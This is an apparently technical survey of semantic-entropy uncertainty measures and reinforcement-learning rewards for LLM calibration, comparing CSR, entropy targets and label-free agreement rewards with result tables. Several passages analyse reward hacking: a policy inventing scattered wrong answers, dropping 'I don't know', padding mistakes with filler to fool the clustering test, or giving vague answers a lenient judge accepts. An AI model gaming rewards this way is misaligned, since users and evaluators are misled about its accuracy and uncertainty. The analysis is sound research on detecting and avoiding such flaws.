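Suppose we ask a model ten times who was US president in 1962 and get "JFK" five times, "John F. Kennedy" four times and "Lyndon Johnson" once.

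| | Grouped by wording | Grouped by meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | 50%, 40%, 10% | 90%, 10% |
| Σ q(a)² | 0.42 | 0.82 |
| Entropy, −Σ q(a) ln q(a) | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Grouped by wording, the model looks undecided between two answers. Grouped by meaning, it is fairly confident in one.

### Deciding what counts as the same answer

Two responses are commonly treated as equivalent if each entails the other. "He died in Dallas" entails "He died in Texas", but the reverse doesn't hold, so the two go into different groups. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes a greedy procedure that adds each response to an existing group if the response and a member of that group entail each other, and otherwise starts a new group. Other work replaces parts of this procedure. *Do LLM hallucination detectors suffer from low-resource effect?* (2026) turns responses into vectors and groups those with a cosine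 similarity above 0.75. Nakkiran and colleagues have a strong language model reduce each response to a short standard answer.

Grouping rules can produce different groups because pairwise judgments may be inconsistent. A lenient judge might match "1961 or 1962" with both "1961" and "1962" but not match "1961" with "1962". *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) links all matching pairs and treats each connected set as one group, which would put all three responses together. If a rule instead compares each response only with the first member of a group, the result depends on which response comes first.

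*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced *semantic entropy*, the entropy of the grouped answers, as a measure of uncertainty. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used it to detect confabulations, wrong answers that the model produces arbitrarily. Like other uses of resampling, semantic entropy misses errors that the model repeats every time. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes the related problem that instruction-tuned models' answers may vary little in meaning even when the models are uncertain.

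A model can also be calibrated under one grouping rule and miscalibrated under another, as Nakkiran and colleagues point out. Base models that answer without reasoning are usually calibrated when their answers are grouped by meaning. In the example, a model that is right about Kennedy 90% of the time is calibrated under that grouping. But if its confidence is taken to be the 50% share of "JFK" and the grader accepts either name, it looks 40 points underconfident.

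### Calibration with semantic reward

Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, train the grouped distribution directly. Their method, *calibration with semantic reward* (CSR), encourages correct responses to agree with one another and wrong ones to differ. Let Q be 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, and let s be the share of the other responses in its group of samples that agree with it. The reward is

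r = Q + λ[Q · s + (1 − Q)(1 − s)].

Yu and colleagues derive the bracket from a logarithmic loss between each agreement verdict and Q. The verdicts and Q are always 0 or 1, so dropping the constants leaves a result that is linear in s and no longer a logarithmic score.

Suppose eight responses contain four correct ones, three that share a wrong answer and one with a different wrong answer. With λ = 1, the rewards are:

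| Response | Agreement with the other seven | Correctness reward | CSR reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3/7 | 1 | 1.43 |
| Common wrong answer | 2/7 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Lone wrong answer | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

Correctness-only training treats all four wrong responses alike, whereas CSR penalizes the repeated mistake relative to the lone one. CSR uses the responses GRPO already samples, but a group of eight needs 28 pairwise judgments in addition to eight correctness judgments. In a timed run, judging took about a third of the training time.

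### A test of the CSR reward

The 70/30 class shows whether the reward is proper. When A and B are the only answers, every response that disagrees with a wrong response is correct. The bracket therefore equals the share of the other responses that are correct. This share is the same whether the response itself says A or B, so the bracket doesn't push the model towards 70/30.

Subtracting the group mean brings back a small effect, because a correct response has one fewer correct response among the others than an incorrect response does. For a group of eight, the advantage is the correctness-only advantage multiplied by 1 − λ/7. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which removes that factor. CSR is therefore identical to ordinary GRPO on this class, and its best policy answers A every time, so the reward isn't proper.

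Comparing CSR with Fan's reward, which is correctness minus the probability of the answer, shows why. Both rewards fall when a wrong answer becomes more common, but when a correct answer becomes more common, Fan's reward for it falls while CSR's rises.

With many possible answers, CSR has a different problem. Suppose a model's best guess is right 30% of the time, and the model can also invent a new wrong answer whenever it likes. At λ = 1, a best guess with probability q earns on average

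0.3(1 + q) + 0.7(1 − q) = 1 − 0.4q,

while an invented answer that no other response repeats earns 1. Inventing answers is always at least as good, so the best share for the guess is zero. At λ = 0.8 it is 19%, and under Fan's reward it is the calibrated 30%. This is confidence reward hacking with disagreement in place of a low stated confidence.

In the extreme case, when Yu and colleagues trained Llama on the bracket alone, accuracy on HotpotQA fell to about 3% within 2,000 training examples. They recognize that a lone correct response gets the lowest reward in such a group, and they start λ at 0.8 so that the correctness term can outweigh this. But λ rises to 1.2 during training, and once it passes 1, a lone correct response again earns less than scattered wrong ones. On Qwen3-14B, the usual range of λ lowered accuracy, so they reduced it to between 0.5 and 0.7.

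### What CSR achieved

The main experiments used three instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, trained on 10,000 HotpotQA questions without the source paragraphs. GPT-4.1 nano judged correctness and equivalence. The tests covered HotpotQA and three other question-answering datasets, with 16 responses per question. Confidence was e^(−semantic entropy), except for RLCR, where it was the stated confidence.

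| Model and training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, four datasets | AUROC, four datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: before | 18.8% | 0.295 | 0.173 | 0.747 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: correctness only | 30.8% | 0.257 | 0.186 | 0.767 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: RLCR | 28.2% | 0.176 | 0.163 | 0.702 |
| Llama-3.1-8B: CSR | 27.0% | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.834 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: before | 23.6% | 0.305 | 0.259 | 0.788 |
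| Qwen2.5-7B: correctness only | 25.5% | 0.301 | 0.258 | 0.782 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: RLCR | 21.0% | 0.237 | 0.199 | 0.703 |
| Qwen2.5-7B: CSR | 24.4% | 0.115 | 0.111 | 0.868 |
| Mistral-7B: before | 24.6% | 0.256 | 0.201 | 0.743 |
| Mistral-7B: correctness only | 30.7% | 0.253 | 0.206 | 0.748 |
| Mistral-7B: RLCR | 30.4% | 0.212 | 0.184 | 0.675 |
| Mistral-7B: CSR | 29.8% | 0.097 | 0.130 | 0.805 |

CSR clearly improved both measures over correctness-only training, though accuracy on HotpotQA fell by one to four points. Accuracy did not collapse as it did with the bracket alone. An improper reward can still lower ECE when it moves the model's confidence in the right direction. These models were wrong on most HotpotQA questions and often repeated the same mistake, so making their wrong answers more varied reduced overconfidence where it was greatest.

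The comparison with RLCR is less fair because Yu and colleagues trained RLCR with source paragraphs, as its designers did, but tested it without them. When they supplied paragraphs to every method, the average ECE for Qwen2.5-7B over three datasets was 0.085 with CSR, 0.094 with correctness-only training and 0.101 with RLCR. Another baseline, which applies a logarithmic score to stated confidence, came close to CSR's four-dataset ECE on Qwen (0.122) and Mistral (0.133).

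The AUROC figures also measure different things. For sampled answers, a question counts as correct if at least half of its 16 responses are correct. If the responses scatter so widely that no answer reaches half, the question has low confidence and almost always counts as wrong, which helps AUROC. CSR rewards this scattering. RLCR is scored on whether its single answer to each question is right, so its AUROC doesn't get this benefit.

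The quantity e^(−semantic entropy) is also not quite the right confidence, because it makes a calibrated policy look underconfident. If a perfectly calibrated policy splits its answers 70/30 between two meanings, this quantity is 54%, but the average sampled answer is right 58% of the time. For a 90/10 split, the figures are 72% and 82%.

CSR nearly eliminated abstention as well. Llama declined to answer in 12.6% of its HotpotQA responses before training, 5.3% after correctness-only training and 0.1% after CSR. A plausible reason is that the reward counts "I don't know" as a wrong answer and is lower for repeating the same wrong answer than for making up different ones. A user who draws 16 samples can recognize the model's uncertainty from their disagreement, but can't do so from a single made-up answer.

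### Stating sampled uncertainty in one response

Sampling 16 responses for every question takes a lot of compute. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (Jenane, Walha et al., 2026) does the sampling before training and teaches the model to state the result as a single number.

One method samples several answers per question and turns them into vectors. It then builds a matrix from the similarities between the vectors, scales it so that its eigenvalues λ_i add up to 1, and computes the *von Neumann entropy*, −Σ λ_i ln λ_i. If all answers are identical, one eigenvalue is 1 and the entropy is zero. Two unrelated groups of equal size give eigenvalues of ½ and ½ and an entropy of 0.69. If the two groups have a similarity of 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.56. The measure therefore accounts for partial similarity without assigning each response to a group.

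Entropy is not a probability of error, so the next step is *Platt scaling*. It fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters that turns an entropy into an error probability, using held-out questions with correctness labels. The result, u*, is the training target. In the final step, the model sees a question and a finished answer, reasons briefly and states an uncertainty u. GRPO rewards it with

1 − max(0.05, |u − u*|).

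This target, unlike DCPO's, is a fixed number for each question, so using absolute distance does no harm and the best report is u* itself, give or take five points. The answers are also fixed, so the model can't gain by answering wrongly.

Jenane and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 18,000 questions from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and also tested it on GSM8K:

| Method | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, GSM8K | AUROC, GSM8K |
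|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.420 | 0.519 | 0.322 | 0.538 |
| Untrained, with reasoning | 0.342 | 0.662 | 0.223 | 0.622 |
| Brier reward | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Entropy target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

The entropy target gave much better calibration than the Brier reward but no better ranking. The calibration gap may be partly due to dividing by the group's standard deviation, which harms calibration when the target is a single noisy outcome but not when it is the same fixed number for the whole group. If Jenane and colleagues used standard GRPO, this division would have harmed the calibration of their Brier baseline. The original RLCR avoided this problem by leaving out the division.

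The target u* depends only on entropy, so a mistake that the model makes in every sample gets the same low uncertainty as a fact it reliably knows. A Brier reward uses whether each answer is correct and can in principle separate the two, which may explain its slightly higher AUROC.

### Rewarding agreement without labels

Some methods train on agreement and use no correctness labels. EMPO, which He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) review in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, rewards each response with the fraction of responses that share its meaning. On average this reward is Σ q(a)², the agreement term from Fan's analysis. Maximizing it lowers the entropy of the answers whether they are right or wrong.

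He and colleagues analyse majority voting, which TTRL uses as its reward. With a KL penalty of weight β, a fully optimized step multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β). At β = 1, a majority answer that starts at 40% would rise to 64%, 83% and then 93% over three steps. Real updates go only part of the way to this optimum, but He and colleagues prove that the policy still converges on the initial majority answer as long as that answer stays in the majority and each update makes it more likely.

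Mohri and colleagues tested two such rewards in their coherence experiments with paraphrased questions. Coherence-GRPO rewards answers that match the most common one across both versions of a question. Pairwise-GRPO rewards a response for its average similarity to all the others, so it doesn't need a program to extract a final answer. Mohri and colleagues chose the majority answer as the target for Coherence-GRPO because it sharpens the policy, though an average of the two answer distributions would also have worked.

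| Model | GSM8K: before | Coherence | Pairwise | TriviaQA: before | Coherence | Pairwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 75.1% | 80.4% | 79.6% | 33.0% | 32.9% | 35.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 66.2% | 69.4% | 72.7% | 39.1% | 40.3% | 47.9% |
| Phi-3-mini | 73.7% | 81.5% | 82.9% | 32.0% | 32.0% | 45.5% |

The TriviaQA figures count exact matches with a reference answer. Phi-3's exact matches rose by 13.5 points, but its word overlap with the references rose by only 7.8, so part of the pairwise gain on TriviaQA may come from more standard wording. These experiments measured accuracy but not calibration.

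Such gains don't last indefinitely. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on a mathematics dataset with majority voting. At first this worked about as well as training on correct labels, but later the majority reward kept rising while accuracy on test problems fell. Even with the most stable settings, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Rewards based on token probabilities failed in other ways. Some models gave shorter and shorter responses, and others repeated themselves.

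He and colleagues tested the effect of individual problems by training on 25 of them, one at a time, with a reward for high-probability responses. In 22 cases, the model only became more confident in the answer it already preferred, whether right or wrong. But training on problems that the model mostly answered wrong also changed its answers to two unseen problems from wrong to right. They recommend label-free training for small, specific datasets, where they saw no collapse.

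There is little direct evidence on calibration. Van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback*, measured ECE, but for a different label-free signal. They ranked ten solutions per question by the probability gap between the most likely and second most likely tokens in the answer, then trained on these rankings with PPO or DPO.

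| Model and test | Accuracy: before | PPO | ECE: before | PPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, ARC Easy | 97.0% | 97.0% | 0.161 | 0.051 | 0.188 |
| Phi-2, CommonsenseQA | 54.5% | 61.1% | 0.251 | 0.196 | 0.309 |
| Gemma 2, GSM8K | 85.6% | 88.1% | 0.122 | 0.125 | 0.174 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K | 53.7% | 58.6% | 0.429 | 0.419 | 0.382 |

The large improvement on ARC Easy fits the sharpening account. A model that is right 97% of the time can have an ECE of 0.16 only if it is mostly underconfident, so raising its confidence brings it closer to its accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, if Phi-2 was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its ECE, which is about 80% before PPO and 81% after. In that case, its confidence barely changed and ECE fell because accuracy rose.

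### When the grouping is wrong

Clustering errors change what training rewards. Take the 70/30 class with Fan's reward, and suppose the grader accepts two wordings of A but the clustering rule puts them in separate groups. At the optimum, all three groups earn the same average reward. If each wording of A has probability u and B has probability w, this means

0.7 − u = 0.3 − w, with 2u + w = 1.

The solution is u = 47% and w = 7%, so the total for A is 93% instead of 70%. Splitting A made it look less common than it was, and a proper score on the wrong groups trained the model to be overconfident.

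Merging A and B into one group is also harmful. Both answers then have a measured share of 100%, so the penalties cancel and only the difference in correctness remains. The policy moves toward answering A every time, as it does under correctness-only training. If the grouping rule joins all connected responses, a single false link can cause the merge.

Equivalence tests that use less compute make such errors more likely. Yu and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a threshold on word overlap, both in CSR training and in evaluation. Average ECE stayed within 0.01 of the original, but average AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.06. On MS MARCO, where answers are full sentences, AUROC fell by 0.15 for Qwen and 0.13 for Mistral, probably because paraphrases ended up in separate groups.

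A model can also learn to exploit the clustering test during training. CSR rewards wrong responses that the test judges to be different, and adding words is an easy way to make them seem so. A two-word answer and a ten-word response that contains it have an overlap score (F1) of only 0.33, below the threshold of 0.5 that Yu and colleagues used for Llama. A policy that learned to pad its mistakes with varied filler would appear uncertain while repeating the same error. If the evaluation used the same clustering rule, the policy's ECE and AUROC would look good too.

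There is some evidence that this didn't happen with the language-model judge. CSR's responses were about as long as those from correctness-only training. Three other confidence measures, which compare words rather than using the judge, favoured CSR over both the starting model and correctness-only training in 17 of 18 comparisons. But varied wording would affect those measures too, so a stronger test would be to have people group a sample of the trained model's wrong answers.

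A judge that accepts vague answers creates the opposite incentive, which is to answer vaguely. In CSR, the same prompt decides whether two responses agree and whether a response matches the reference. An answer like "a Democratic president of the 1960s" could pass both checks and earn the full reward. Rewards based only on agreement don't require a match with the reference, so a model can earn the maximum by giving the same empty reply to every question.
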